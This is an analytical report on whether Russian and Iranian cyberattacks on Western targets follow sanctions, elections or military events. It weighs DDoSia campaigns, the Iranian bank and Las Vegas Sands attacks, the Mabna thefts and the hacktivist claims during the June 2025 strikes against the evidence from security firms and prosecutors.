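### Sanctions packages, elections and military aid

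Álvarez reports that DDoSia attacks intensified around NATO summits, Ukrainian holidays, the implementation of EU sanctions and major announcements of military aid, but he gives no dates or figures for these peaks. The security company SOCRadar finds that campaigns typically start within 24 to 72 hours of events such as sanctions announcements, military aid and countries joining NATO.

Examples of attacks that follow an event are too easy to find. Recorded Future counted a median of 50 targets a day between July 2024 and July 2025, and never fewer than 14, so some attack follows every event. If 50 events a year qualify and each has a three-day window, the windows can cover up to 150 days.

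It is fairer to start with the sanctions and then look for attacks. The EU adopted four packages of sanctions against Russia in 2025.

| EU package | Adopted | Reported DDoSia activity around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 16th | 24 February 2025 | Attacks on Italy on 14–15 February and on France on 10 March |
| 17th | 20 May 2025 | No wave singled out by Recorded Future |
| 18th | 18 July 2025 | Targeting paused from 15 to 23 July |
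| 19th | 23 October 2025 | Attacks on Denmark around its local elections in November |

None of these attacks began within 72 hours of an EU sanctions package. The group linked the Italian attacks to Italian officials' statements in support of Ukraine. It said the French ones were retaliation for President Emmanuel Macron's support for Ukraine and for a European armed force. The pause in July followed an international police operation against the group, which led to two arrests and took more than 100 computer systems offline. DDoSia therefore could not have retaliated for the 18th package within SOCRadar's window. The group attacked the most targets, 669, in January 2025, when the EU adopted no package.

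This comparison is rough, because security companies tend to describe the waves of attacks that stand out and could easily miss a small increase after a sanctions package. The logs Álvarez used are now public, so a researcher could use them to repeat Lutscher's analysis.

A single sanctions package can be dated in several ways. The European Commission proposed the 21st package in June 2026, and ambassadors agreed on it on 23 July, according to Xinhua's *EU agrees on 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026). The EU formally adopted it afterwards, as RFE/RL's *ЕС принял 21-й пакет санкций против России за войну в Украине* reported. Someone looking for retaliation could match an attack to any of these three dates.

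Two campaigns have a plausible link to sanctions. In June 2022 Lithuania began to enforce EU sanctions on goods crossing it to reach Kaliningrad, a Russian territory separated from the rest of Russia. NoName057(16) called its attacks on Lithuania "revenge for Kaliningrad". The group was reacting to Lithuania's enforcement of the sanctions, which visibly affected Russian territory, rather than to the EU's adoption of them.

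In the second campaign, from 8 to 14 December 2025, the group attacked 155 web domains, mainly in Belgium and Ukraine, according to SOCRadar's *DDoSia Campaign Targeting Belgium* (2025). That week EU governments were deciding what to do with frozen Russian state assets, most of which are in Belgium. Two weeks later the group attacked 158 domains, mainly in Finland and France, according to SOCRadar's *Cyberattacks Continue Despite Peace Talks* (2025). The number of domains hardly changed, so if events influenced these campaigns, they mainly affected which countries the group chose.

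The timing of the attacks fits elections better than sanctions packages. Danish political parties and municipal websites appeared on the target lists around the local elections in November 2025. The attacks resumed shortly after Denmark announced a general election for 24 March 2026, and spread to ministries, courts, energy providers and organisations in Greenland. In Austria, the group attacked before the September 2024 election and stopped afterwards. It resumed in mid-November, once it was clear that the pro-Russian Freedom Party, which had come first, would not be in the government.

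Election dates are useful evidence because an analyst can't choose them to fit the attacks. But these are only a few of many elections, and the operators apparently also look for other moments of public attention. Around Easter 2026 they targeted Danish airports, ticketing services, postal shops and local electrical firms, which had little to do with politics.

The evidence on military aid is less clear. Recorded Future's most precisely dated example is a military operation, Ukraine's offensive into Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024. The number of targets rose from 57 the day before to 82 that day and peaked at 83 on 8 August, with the operators focusing on Poland, Italy and Spain. They had only a few hours to react on the first day, so part of the rise may be a coincidence.

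The Czech Republic, a major supplier of arms to Ukraine, was a target throughout 2024, but the attacks ended in January 2025. By then the party expected to win that year's election had said it would stop sending ammunition. Recorded Future connects the end of the attacks to the party's position, though the attackers may have had other reasons for stopping.

Military aid may explain which countries NoName057(16) attacks, since several of Ukraine's main European supporters are among its most frequent targets. Elections better explain the timing of the attacks. The group's operators seem to have deliberately avoided the United States, even though it has given Ukraine a great deal of military aid and imposed many sanctions on Russia. Recorded Future could not establish why. This avoidance is also the opposite of what Lutscher's result for technologically advanced countries would suggest.

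### Technology companies among the targets

Recorded Future classified 10.19% of DDoSia attacks as targeting technology, media and telecommunications, compared with 41.09% for government and the public sector and 12.44% for transport and logistics. It counted 3,776 targeted hosts (separate websites or servers) in just over a year. If the 10.19% share also applies to hosts, about 385 were in technology, media and telecommunications. The number of technology companies must be lower, because the category also includes media companies and one company can own several hosts.

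The mix of targets varies between campaigns. In the Belgian campaign, most of the attacks were on private companies, especially in telecommunications, utilities and industry. In March 2025, by contrast, the group claimed more than 475 attacks, focusing on government websites in Spain, Taiwan and Ukraine, according to figures from the security company Netscout in Digital Watch's *Experts highlight escalating scale and complexity of global DDoS activity in 2025*. The French attacks came in the same month, so even a clear reaction to one politician's speech may be a small part of the group's activity.

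DDoSia's operators regularly attack technology companies, though these are not their main targets. They seem to attack them, as they do airports and banks, because people in the country notice when the service fails. There is little sign that they choose companies for their technology.

### Theft of technology that Russia struggles to buy

Spies choose some companies for their technology, and the most direct European evidence of a link to sanctions comes from the Netherlands. In May 2025 the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, published their findings on Laundry Bear, a hacking group that Western agencies warned about again in July 2026. Microsoft calls the group Void Blizzard and traced its activity back to at least April 2024. The Dutch services found the group while investigating a September 2024 hack of the Dutch police. The hackers had used a stolen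 cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in, to enter a police account and copy the work contact details of staff.

The services found that Laundry Bear had also attacked companies that make advanced technology Russia struggles to buy because of Western sanctions. The group was looking for information about Western governments' purchases of military equipment and their arms deliveries to Ukraine.

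The choice of companies suggests that Russia is trying to steal what it can't buy, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Russian spies would probably target many of the same products without sanctions. Governments restrict products that would be useful to an enemy's armed forces, and Russian spies would want those products even if they were on open sale.

To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know whether the hackers began targeting these companies after governments restricted the companies' products, and whether they left makers of equally advanced but unrestricted products alone. The Dutch services did not name the companies or say how many there were, so outsiders can't check. Microsoft's earliest date for the group is ten years after the first sanctions over Ukraine and two years after the much wider export controls of 2022. This timing is consistent with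 the restrictions having a slow effect, but it doesn't help much, because a new spying group could have appeared then for many other reasons.

It also isn't clear how Russia would use what Laundry Bear takes, which is largely email. A company's email may contain some designs, but usually not everything a competitor needs to make a product. The email would probably be more useful for learning who distributes the product, who buys it and at what price, which could help someone smuggle it into Russia but wouldn't replace smuggling.

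Russia has some use for stolen designs. Some sanctioned states respond by building their own technology, according to an article by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Its example is Russia, which Ukrainian authorities said in September 2025 was developing equivalents of Western electronics for military use. Stolen plans would help engineers who have to copy a foreign component, though the example doesn't involve any known theft.

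As evidence of a link to sanctions, Unit 26165's 2026 break-ins at a naval shipbuilder and a maker of military aircraft engines have the same weakness.

### Sanctions on the hackers themselves

Western governments also sanction hackers, usually by freezing their assets and banning them from travelling. In September 2025 RUSI brought together current and former British, American and EU officials, researchers and company security experts to discuss whether this works. They concluded that sanctions can make hacking slower, riskier and more expensive, but do not stop it.

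The effect of sanctions depends on whom they target. Russian intelligence officers rarely have money in the West or travel there, and some have received praise at home after being named. Iranian hackers have suffered more when sanctions cut them off from Western technology and finance. Companies that hackers rely on, such as cryptocurrency exchanges and technology suppliers, are more vulnerable than intelligence officers because these companies need banks and customers.

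The EU has rarely imposed sanctions for cyberattacks. Between 2019 and the meeting, it listed only 17 people and four organisations, whereas its sanctions over the war in Ukraine had covered hundreds since 2022. All 27 member states must agree to each listing, and they are often unwilling to share the intelligence behind it. The process can take so long that the sanctions no longer seem connected to the attack. EPC's *Cyber sanctions*, a policy brief from March 2026, still found problems with attribution, decision-making and enforcement.

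RUSI's conclusions rest largely on the participants' experience, because there is little data on how much money governments have frozen or whether attacks fell afterwards. The participants who were officials also had some interest in finding that their own policy had achieved something.

Sanctioning a single hosting company may make little difference to an operation like DDoSia. About 7.5% of the addresses that its volunteers' computers connected to were on the network of Aeza, a Russian hosting company that the US Treasury sanctioned in July 2025. Most of Recorded Future's data predate the sanctions, so they can't show whether the group left Aeza. But a German company still provided Aeza with a major internet connection afterwards. The group also used 56 other networks, and its servers lasted only nine days on average, so its operators were already used to moving.

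## Iran from 2012 to 2020: bank attacks, a casino and the killing of Soleimani

Iran's record looks more like retaliation than Russia's does. Between 2011 and 2014 Iranian hackers disrupted dozens of American banks and destroyed much of a casino company's network, and there is evidence that in both cases they were responding to something Americans had said or done. Many people expected more attacks of this kind when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and again when it killed an Iranian general in 2020.

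### The campaign against American banks

In March 2016 US prosecutors published charges against seven Iranians who worked for ITSecTeam and Mersad, two private security companies with contracts from the Iranian government, including the IRGC. The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* alleges that the seven took part in a DDoS campaign against about 46 American banks and other financial companies. Its allegations are much more detailed than anything the banks published.

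Both companies first built a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. ITSecTeam's hackers scanned the internet for computers running out-of-date website software, broke into thousands of them and installed malware. They also leased servers, some in the United States, to study victims' systems before an attack, send commands and watch the effects. At its peak, the attack traffic reached about 140 gigabits a second, up to three times what a victim's servers could handle.

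The attacks began in about December 2011 and were sporadic until September 2012. They then came nearly every week until about May 2013, usually between Tuesday and Thursday during American business hours. Prosecutors counted at least 176 days of attacks. Mersad joined in September 2012 and took part on about 150 days, which leaves about 26 days of attacks in the first nine months.

On some days hundreds of thousands of customers couldn't reach their accounts online. The victims spent tens of millions of dollars responding to the attacks, very roughly $400,000 to $2 million each. The attackers stole no customer account data, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians For Conducting Coordinated Campaign*. They apparently wanted to stop the banks from doing business online at times when people would notice.

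At least two of the victims were not banks or stock exchanges. Fidelity National Information Services sells technology to banks, so it fits with the other victims. Dark Reading's *DOJ Indicts 7 Iranian Hackers For Attacks On US Banks* reported that ITSecTeam also attacked the telecoms company AT&T in August 2012. Prosecutors did not say why it chose AT&T.

### Sanctions or sabotage as the motive

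Prosecutors also didn't say what had provoked the campaign. A previously unknown group claimed the attacks at the time, according to Tom's Guide, and said it was protesting against an American-made film that insulted the Prophet Muhammad. But the attacks had begun months before the film caused an outcry, so the film can't have been the original reason.

Sanctions are a more plausible motive. The United States and the EU tightened sanctions on Iran's banks and oil exports in 2012, and attacking American banks would be an obvious way to retaliate for sanctions on Iranian ones. In his 2020 article on Iran, Lutscher writes only that the attacks were "supposedly" a response to sanctions.

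Stuxnet also gave Iran a reason to retaliate. This computer worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, had damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and several news organisations attributed it to the United States and Israel.

The best evidence on the motive is a secret US National Security Agency (NSA) memo from April 2013, *Iran- Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, which The Intercept (2015) published. The NSA reported that intercepted communications indicated that the attacks were retaliation for "Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" and that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks.

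The Council on Foreign Relations takes this to mean Stuxnet. That is the most natural reading, because the phrase fits sabotage better than sanctions on banks and oil. But the NSA didn't name Stuxnet or quote the intercepts. The sanctions were also meant to make Iran limit its nuclear programme, so Iranian officials could have had both Stuxnet and the sanctions in mind.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. The NSA dated the series of attacks from August 2012, when the new sanctions were recent and Stuxnet had been public for two years. Prosecutors dated the first attacks from December 2011, before most of those sanctions. The hackers also needed time to prepare, because Mersad was founded only in early 2011 and both companies had to break into thousands of computers before they could attack a bank. Even if Iran had decided to retaliate soon after it learned of Stuxnet, the attacks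 would probably have come much later.

The intercepts are fairly good evidence that the bank attacks were retaliation in the nuclear dispute, and sabotage was probably part of the reason. It isn't possible to say how much the sanctions added.

The NSA also described an Iranian attack that more closely resembled one Iran had suffered. In April 2012 a destructive cyberattack hit Iran's oil industry. Four months later Iran destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The NSA thought Iran had learned from the April attack. In April 2013 the agency had no sign that Iran was planning a similar attack on an American or British target, though it didn't rule one out. Ten months later Iranian hackers carried out a destructive attack on an American casino company.

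### Las Vegas Sands and its owner's words

In October 2013, Sheldon Adelson, who ran and largely owned Las Vegas Sands, suggested at a discussion in New York that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning, and then threaten to drop the next one on Tehran. His spokesman later called the remark hyperbole, according to The Algemeiner (2014). Two weeks after the discussion, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said America "should slap these prating people in the mouth", according to a Bloomberg article in the Macau Daily Times.

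Hackers began looking for weaknesses in the networks of Sands, the casino company. By January 2014 they were focusing on its casino in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where they broke into the VPN, according to Nextgov's *Sands Casino Corporate Systems Eviscerated by Iranians* (2014). In February they attacked the company's Las Vegas network with malware that ruined about three quarters of the servers there.

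The Las Vegas Sun reported that email and most phones stopped working, but hotel key cards, slot machines and lifts still worked, so guests saw little of the damage. Recovering the data and building new systems cost at least $40 million. This one attack may have cost about as much as the whole campaign against 46 financial companies.

The attackers gave their reason in a message on the Bethlehem casino's website. They called it a crime to encourage anyone to use weapons of mass destruction, according to Israel National News, and signed the message "Anti WMD team".

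At the time, the company confirmed only that unidentified hackers had broken into its network and stolen customer data, including credit card and Social Security numbers, according to a later report in the Hartford Business Journal. The US government did not officially blame Iran until a year later, when Clapper (2015), the director of national intelligence, did so in *Worldwide Threat Assessment*, a statement to the Senate. He called the attack and North Korea's attack on Sony the first two destructive cyberattacks by foreign states on American soil.

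The choice of victim supports the attackers' message. Criminals also attack casinos for money and card numbers, but they would have had little reason to destroy the servers. Sands had no role in American policy on Iran and probably held little information that an intelligence service would want. Iran had little apparent reason to choose the company except to punish Adelson.

It is less clear who made the decision. Khamenei's remark came before the attack, but there is no public evidence that he ordered it. A commander or contractor might have launched it expecting him to approve.

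Sands was a suitable target because people closely associated the company with Adelson and the hackers could get in through one of its smaller casinos. A private company was probably also a safer target than a government agency. Up to 2020, countries such as Iran had generally picked targets that were unlikely to provoke the full force of American cyberattacks, according to the Macau Daily Times article. The Iran Primer's *The Invisible U.S.-Iran Cyber War* finds that Iran mainly targeted private companies rather than US government systems. The banks also fit this pattern, since they were famous, American and privately owned.

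An owner's statements are still a poor predictor of an attack. Many American politicians and executives have called for harsh action against Iran, and no similar attack on their organisations is publicly known. The attackers destroyed the servers almost four months after Adelson's speech, so anyone who looked for retaliation only in the first few weeks would have found nothing.

### The surges that people predicted in 2018 and 2020

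Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. The bank attacks had happened under earlier sanctions, so it was reasonable to expect similar attacks.

American charges covering those years describe spying. The Justice Department accused an IRGC member and two associates of keeping a target list of more than 1,800 online accounts between about July 2015 and February 2019, and of sending their targets deceptive emails. The list included accounts at aerospace and satellite technology companies.

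This campaign began in about the month when Iran reached the agreement and continued for about nine months after the United States left it. The American exit therefore can't be why the hackers started targeting satellite companies. They may have worked harder after it, but the total covers the whole period and can't show whether they did.

Bloomberg's January 2020 review of Iranian attacks includes no destructive attack on an American company after Sands. Its most recent example is from 2019, when Microsoft reported that hackers linked to Iran's government had tried to get into the email accounts of a presidential campaign, current and former officials, and journalists. The campaign was reportedly Donald Trump's, and the hackers failed to get into its accounts. Iran had a special reason to watch the president who had left the agreement, but foreign governments spy on American presidential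 candidates anyway.

The prediction of a surge became more urgent after an American drone strike killed General Qassem Soleimani on 3 January 2020. Norman Roule, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that cyberattacks "will almost certainly increase" in the coming months. James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, thought Iran would want a dramatic target if it chose a cyberattack.

The first reported victim was the Federal Depository Library Program, a little-known programme that gives the public free access to government publications. On 4 January news emerged that someone had covered its website with pro-Iranian messages. CISA confirmed the defacement but had no confirmation that hackers working for Iran were responsible. The choice of such an obscure victim suggests opportunism. US prosecutors later charged two young men, an Iranian and a Palestinian, with defacing American websites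 in revenge for the killing. The Iranian government itself retaliated by firing missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

Lutscher, writing within days of Soleimani's death, thought the Iranian government was unlikely to respond with large disruptive cyberattacks. Governments can hide their part in a cyberattack, but the damage is usually limited and temporary, so he considered cyberattacks a poor substitute for military force. He expected citizens and pro-government groups to protest with defacements and DDoS attacks, as Russians probably had in 2014. His analysis had found no systematic evidence that aggressive foreign policy events lead to direct responses in cyberspace.

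The defacements fit his forecast, but this last conclusion goes further than his data. He studied DDoS attacks after American and EU sanctions, and killing a general is a much greater provocation. His study ended in 2016, so it doesn't cover the American exit from the nuclear agreement. He left out wipers such as the one used on Sands. He could also have missed much of the bank campaign, because a botnet of hijacked computers doesn't need false return addresses.

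His finding is still evidence against the assumption that every act of pressure brings a wave of attacks. But retaliation can be rare and still do a lot of damage. One exceptional campaign would hardly change an average over many sanctions decisions, even though the banks had to deal with this one on 176 days.

### Theft without a trigger

Iranian hackers also stole from Western companies and universities for years without apparent provocation. On 18 August 2026, US prosecutors charged 17 members of the Mabna Institute, a Tehran company that worked for the IRGC and other Iranian government and university clients. The Justice Department's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) lists victims at 322 universities, at least 42 American companies, 11 European companies and at least five US federal and state agencies.

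When prosecutors charged the first nine of the 17 defendants in 2018, they knew of 36 American corporate victims. Eleven of these victims were technology companies, the largest group, according to the Justice Department's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*. The others included five consulting firms, four marketing firms, three academic publishers and two companies that sold cars online. The 2026 charges also mention unnamed technology firms and defence contractors, according to Defense One's *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (2026).

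The hackers got into companies' email with password sprays, using staff names and addresses they had collected from the internet. When a password worked, they copied the whole mailbox and often set it to forward new messages to them. They sent professors emails that seemed to come from a colleague at another university. These emails praised a recent article and linked to others, but the links led to a copy of the professor's own university login page. The hackers targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts and got into about 8,000.

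They took at least 31.5 terabytes of academic material. Prosecutors say American universities had spent $3.4 billion on obtaining the material, but this figure does not measure the universities' losses.

The thefts from universities began in about 2013 and continued until at least December 2017. During that time Iran negotiated the nuclear agreement and received relief from sanctions, so the thefts didn't depend on a crisis. They may have slowed when relations improved, but prosecutors didn't publish yearly figures that would show this.

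Sanctions could still have had a slow effect. The institute's founders wanted to help Iranian universities and research organisations get foreign scientific material, which sanctions may have made harder to pay for. But the hackers took work from every field, including the social sciences, and also took the mailboxes of a food and drink company, which doesn't look like a search for things Iran could no longer buy.

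Some of the hackers also wanted money. Two websites sold customers in Iran the stolen articles or access to university libraries. Prosecutors say that six of the defendants hacked the television company HBO, and that one of them tried to extort about $6 million in bitcoin from it.

Prosecutors link three of the eight defendants added in 2026 to further intrusions at companies and at least two government bodies. The victims spent more than $20 million investigating and repairing these intrusions, but the announcement doesn't say in which years they happened. The announcement came during a war with Iran, so someone who dated the thefts by it would count them as wartime attacks, although prosecutors had described most of the thefts in March 2018, two months before the United States left the nuclear agreement.

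## The June 2025 strikes on Iran: what followed in the next weeks

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. This was a much greater provocation than the sanctions of 2012 or the killing of General Soleimani in 2020, so it is a good test of whether Iran responds to military force with cyberattacks on American companies. Pro-Iranian groups claimed many DDoS attacks on American websites, but US agencies saw no sign of a coordinated campaign by the Iranian state. The most visibly damaging cyberattacks of the war hit a bank and a cryptocurrency exchange in Iran.

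### The sequence of events

Much of the detail about the first week comes from *Hybrid Warfare Unfolded* (2025) by Radware, a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks.

| Date in 2025 | Events |
|---|---|
| 13 June | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear and military sites, and Iran fires missiles at Israel. A hacktivist group called Mr Hamza and its allies announce a campaign against Israel, the United States and Britain. |
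| 14 June | Hacktivists claim 40 DDoS attacks on Israel, the most on any day that week. |
| Mid-June | IRGC hackers begin to approach Israeli computer scientists and security specialists. |
| 17 June | Predatory Sparrow, a group that opposes Iran's government, claims to have destroyed the data of Bank Sepah. Iran cuts off nearly all internet access. The hacktivist group DieNet threatens to attack the United States if it joins the war. |
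| 18 June | Predatory Sparrow announces that it has broken into the cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex. |
| 21–22 June | The United States bombs Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Truth Social goes offline, and the 313 Team claims responsibility. |
| 23 June | Iran fires missiles at an American air base in Qatar. |
| 24 June | A ceasefire begins. |
| 30 June | US agencies warn companies that Iranian hackers may still attack. |

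By the first weekend, nearly 100 hacktivist groups had taken sides, at least 60 of them with Iran. GovCon Exec reported that the security company SecurityScorecard had identified some hacktivists with IRGC backing.

The Iranian state's own hackers concentrated on Israel. Israelis received text messages that seemed to come from the military's Home Front Command and falsely warned of fuel shortages and an attack on a shelter. Check Point Research's *2025* (2026), a review by an Israeli security company, describes a sharp rise in attempts to hack internet-connected cameras in Israel. The pictures would have shown Iran where its missiles had landed. This was wartime intelligence gathering, much like the GRU's use of cameras to follow aid to Ukraine.

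Check Point's timeline for June also includes a wiper used by Handala. In what may be the same campaign, hackers who were probably from Handala took over an account at an Israeli supplier of customer-management software and used it to email hundreds of Israeli organisations. They told recipients to back up their files with a program that actually overwrote the files with spaces. The message they left on victims' screens was about the war between Israel and Hamas, so they may have planned the attack before 13 June.

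### The attacks on Bank Sepah and Nobitex

Predatory Sparrow presents itself as a hacktivist group, but many analysts see it as a front for Israeli cyber units. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, called the Nobitex attackers an "Israeli-linked supposed hacktivist" group. After the attack on the state-owned Bank Sepah, Iranian media reported that customers couldn't reach their accounts, withdraw cash or use their cards.

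A pro-Israel group hacked Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Elliptic, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, put the loss at more than $90 million (Weiss, 2025, *Pro-Israel group hacks Iranian crypto exchange for $90 million*). Radware cited a lower estimate of $81.7 million.

The hackers destroyed this money instead of keeping it. A cryptocurrency address normally comes from a private key, a secret number that the owner needs in order to spend what the address holds. Predatory Sparrow sent the money to addresses that had long political messages written into them. Anyone can make up an address in the right format, but to find a key that produces a chosen message, one has to try keys at random until one fits. If addresses use 58 different characters, as traditional Bitcoin addresses do, a message of k characters takes about

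58^k

attempts. That is about 200,000 attempts for three characters but about 2 × 10^35 for twenty. Elliptic therefore concluded that the hackers didn't have the keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so nobody could spend the money again.

The theft may have reduced Iran's ability to retaliate, but probably not by much. Elliptic linked Nobitex to relatives of Khamenei, business partners of the IRGC, and IRGC operatives accused of ransomware and other cyberattacks. Some of these people may have lost money. But Nobitex claims 11 million users, most of whom presumably have nothing to do with hacking, and a state can keep its hackers working without a cryptocurrency exchange.

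The attacks more clearly gave Iran a motive to retaliate. In 2012 Iran destroyed data at Saudi Aramco four months after a similar attack on its own oil industry. After the same delay, an attack on an Israeli or American bank in retaliation for the one on Bank Sepah would have come in October 2025, when few people would still have been looking for a response to the June war.

Iran responded defensively at first. The government confirmed that it had shut down the internet to protect the country from cyberattacks (Vercara, 2025). State television also told Iranians to delete WhatsApp, which it accused of spying for Israel. WhatsApp, owned by the frontier developer Meta, denied the accusation and suspected that Iran wanted an excuse to ban the app.

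### The outage at Truth Social

At 7:50 p.m. Eastern time on 21 June, President Donald Trump announced the American strikes on Truth Social, the social media platform he launched in 2022. Users began to report problems at about 8 p.m., according to WJBC, a radio station. Newsmax's *Truth Social Down After Trump Announced Iran Strike* (2025) cites 1,700 reports on Down Detector, which collects complaints about outages. Truth Social was still down at 9:09 and seemed to be working again at about 9:30, according to the Washington Examiner's *Truth Social crashes after Trump announces US bombs Iran*.

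The 313 Team, a pro-Iranian hacktivist group, claimed within hours that it had carried out a DDoS attack on Truth Social. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, confirmed only that the group had taken credit, according to NewsNation's *Iranian-aligned hackers claim responsibility for Truth Social cyberattack*. Other coverage made this sound like confirmation of the attack itself. For example, eSecurity Planet's *US Warns of Iranian Cyber Threats as Tensions Rise* (2025) says the centre "confirmed that the attack originated from Iranian-aligned hacktivists".

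A surge of ordinary users could also have caused the outage, since the president had just announced on the site that the United States had bombed Iran. The timing fits this explanation slightly better. The problems began about ten minutes after the post, so attackers reacting to it would have had little time to choose a target and start the attack. They could have done so with a botnet ready to use, or they might already have planned to attack Truth Social that evening. A DDoS might also have prolonged an outage that users had started.

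The Truth Social outage is well established, but the 313 Team's claim to have caused it is unconfirmed. Neither NewsNation nor the Washington Examiner quotes the company on the cause, which its server logs would probably show. A year later, the emergency-alert company Everbridge had an outage that the 313 Team also claimed to have caused, again without confirmation, according to MazeBolt's *2026 June DDoS Attacks* (2026).

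Truth Social would have been an obvious target for retaliation, because people associate it with Trump as closely as they associated Las Vegas Sands with Sheldon Adelson. But that association would also give a group seeking publicity a reason to claim the outage, whatever its cause.

### The phishing of Israeli specialists

There is better evidence of an espionage campaign against Israelis who work on computer security. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) describes how Educated Manticore, a group believed to work for the IRGC's intelligence organisation, approached computer science and security experts at leading Israeli universities from mid-June. The group, also called APT42 or Charming Kitten, had been sending Israelis fake meeting invitations for years. After the war began, its hackers started to pose as employees of cybersecurity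 companies.

One email came from a supposed analyst called Sarah Novominski, who asked for advice on protecting energy infrastructure, according to Lyons of The Register. The name on her email account had a different spelling. Another expert received a WhatsApp message that proposed an urgent meeting, possibly in person in Tel Aviv, about a "700 percent cyberattack surge since June 12". Radware, a security company, had just published the same figure, so the hackers had probably copied it from the company's publicity.

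The first message never contained a link. Once the expert had replied, the hackers asked for an email address and sent a link to a copy of Google's login page with the address already filled in. The page passed the victim's password to the hackers, who could immediately try it on the real Google site. If Google required a code from the victim's phone, the hackers could use the fake page to collect that too. The page also recorded every keystroke, so the hackers could get a password even if the victim became suspicious before submitting it.

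Check Point found more than 130 web domains, which the hackers had been registering since January, so some were probably for earlier targets. Its researcher Sergey Shykevich told Lyons that the hackers used one or two domains for each person. He thought there were probably dozens of targets but couldn't see how many had lost control of their accounts.

The hackers had also been using the fake login pages since about January. The war therefore seems to have changed whom they approached and what they wrote, but not how they stole passwords. Check Point is an Israeli company and is more likely to notice attacks on Israelis than attacks elsewhere, so it could have missed a similar campaign against American specialists.

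Check Point doesn't say what the hackers wanted from the accounts. Security specialists often advise companies and government bodies, and their email may describe weaknesses that Iran could use later. The hackers could also have used a professor's account to deceive colleagues. Either aim fits wartime intelligence gathering better than retaliation, because the hackers were trying to avoid attention. They copied Google's pages and hosted some of their own pages on Google Sites, neither of which required breaking into Google.

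### Official warnings and company counts

On 22 June the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warned in its *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) that low-level attacks by pro-Iranian hacktivists were "likely" and that hackers affiliated with Iran's government "may" attack American networks. In a press release the same day, DHS (2025) said there were no specific credible threats against the country.

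On 30 June, CISA, the FBI, DC3 and the NSA warned in a joint fact sheet, *Iranian Cyber Actors May Target Vulnerable US Networks and Entities of Interest* (2025), that defence companies with Israeli ties were at increased risk. They also expected many more DDoS attacks on American and Israeli websites. But their examples came from earlier campaigns, mainly during the war in Gaza, when IRGC hackers got into Israeli-made industrial devices at dozens of American organisations. In an accompanying statement, the agencies said they had seen no indications of a coordinated campaign in the United States that they could attribute to Iran.

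Officials have an incentive to warn too often, because people blame them more for missing an attack than for predicting one that never comes. So their statement that they had seen no Iranian campaign is better evidence than their warnings.

Security companies published much larger figures. Radware reported a 700% increase in attacks on Israel, comparing the two days after 12 June with the period immediately before, according to CTech. It attributed the increase to both Iranian state hackers and pro-Iranian groups, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). Comparing such short periods can produce a large percentage from small numbers. For example, if hacktivists claimed 5 attacks one day and 40 on another, that would be a 700% increase.

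After the American strikes, Radware reported an 800% rise in claimed DDoS attacks on American organisations, according to ITPro's *US issues cyber threat warning amid Middle East tensions*. ITPro also reported a 900% drop in attacks on Israel, which is impossible because the number of attacks can't fall by more than 100%. The group Mr Hamza made more than half of the claims against American targets, and two other groups made over 17% each, according to TechRadar's *Mr Hamza, Mysterious Team Bangladesh, and Keynous+ led a massive surge* (2025). Because these three groups made more than 84% of the claims, a few people posting more often could have produced much of the increase. Hacktivists had been claiming attacks on the United States since 13 June, before the American strikes, so the strikes can't explain all of the claims.

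Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial equipment, found 28 attacks by Iranian groups in data from its customers for May and June, up 133% from 12 in March and April (*Threat Actor Activity Related to the Iran Conflict*, 2025). But the war began on 13 June, six weeks into the later period. If the attacks were evenly spread, only about 8 of the 28 came on or after that date.

The Iranian groups in Nozomi's count tried to break into at least 10 American companies, mostly in transport and manufacturing, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nozomi sells industrial security, so its customers probably include many such companies. The Record noted that Nozomi didn't name the companies or describe the attacks. Nozomi also used the announcement to advertise its detection service.

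Antoniuk reports in *Israeli cyber and computer science experts phished by Iran-linked APT42* that Palo Alto Networks had not seen a sharp increase in Iran-linked attacks by 25 June but predicted that they would intensify. The company sells security products, so it had little commercial reason to play down the threat.

Netscout, which sells DDoS protection, recorded more than 15,000 attacks against Iran in June 2025 and 279 against Israel, according to BetaNews' *DDoS attacks dominate threats to critical infrastructure*. Iran therefore received about 54 times as many attacks, even though most of the hacktivist groups supported Iran. Netscout says it counts only attack traffic it observes directly, according to Security MEA's *DDoS Attacks Grow Sharper, Stronger, and More Sophisticated* (2026). It may see more of one country's traffic than the other's, but its figures show that relying on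 attackers' claims can be misleading.

None of these warnings or counts identifies a confirmed Iranian intrusion at an American technology company, though one may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

### Why Iran did so little to American companies

The United States bombed Iran only three days before the ceasefire, which left enough time for a DDoS attack but probably not for a new, deep break-in. The short war doesn't explain why no major attack came later in the summer, though. The attack on Las Vegas Sands came almost four months after Adelson's speech, and a ceasefire doesn't necessarily stop attacks that a government can deny.

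Iran's internet shutdown may have hindered some of its hackers, especially contractors. But the government could have kept its own units connected, and the shutdown did not affect sympathisers abroad. Iranian hackers stayed active. Antoniuk reported that an Iranian group had disrupted public services in Tirana, Albania's capital, in the week of the ceasefire. In late June hackers whom Check Point links to MuddyWater, an Iranian state group, successfully guessed passwords at an Israeli municipality. A month later they used an email account there to send more phishing messages.

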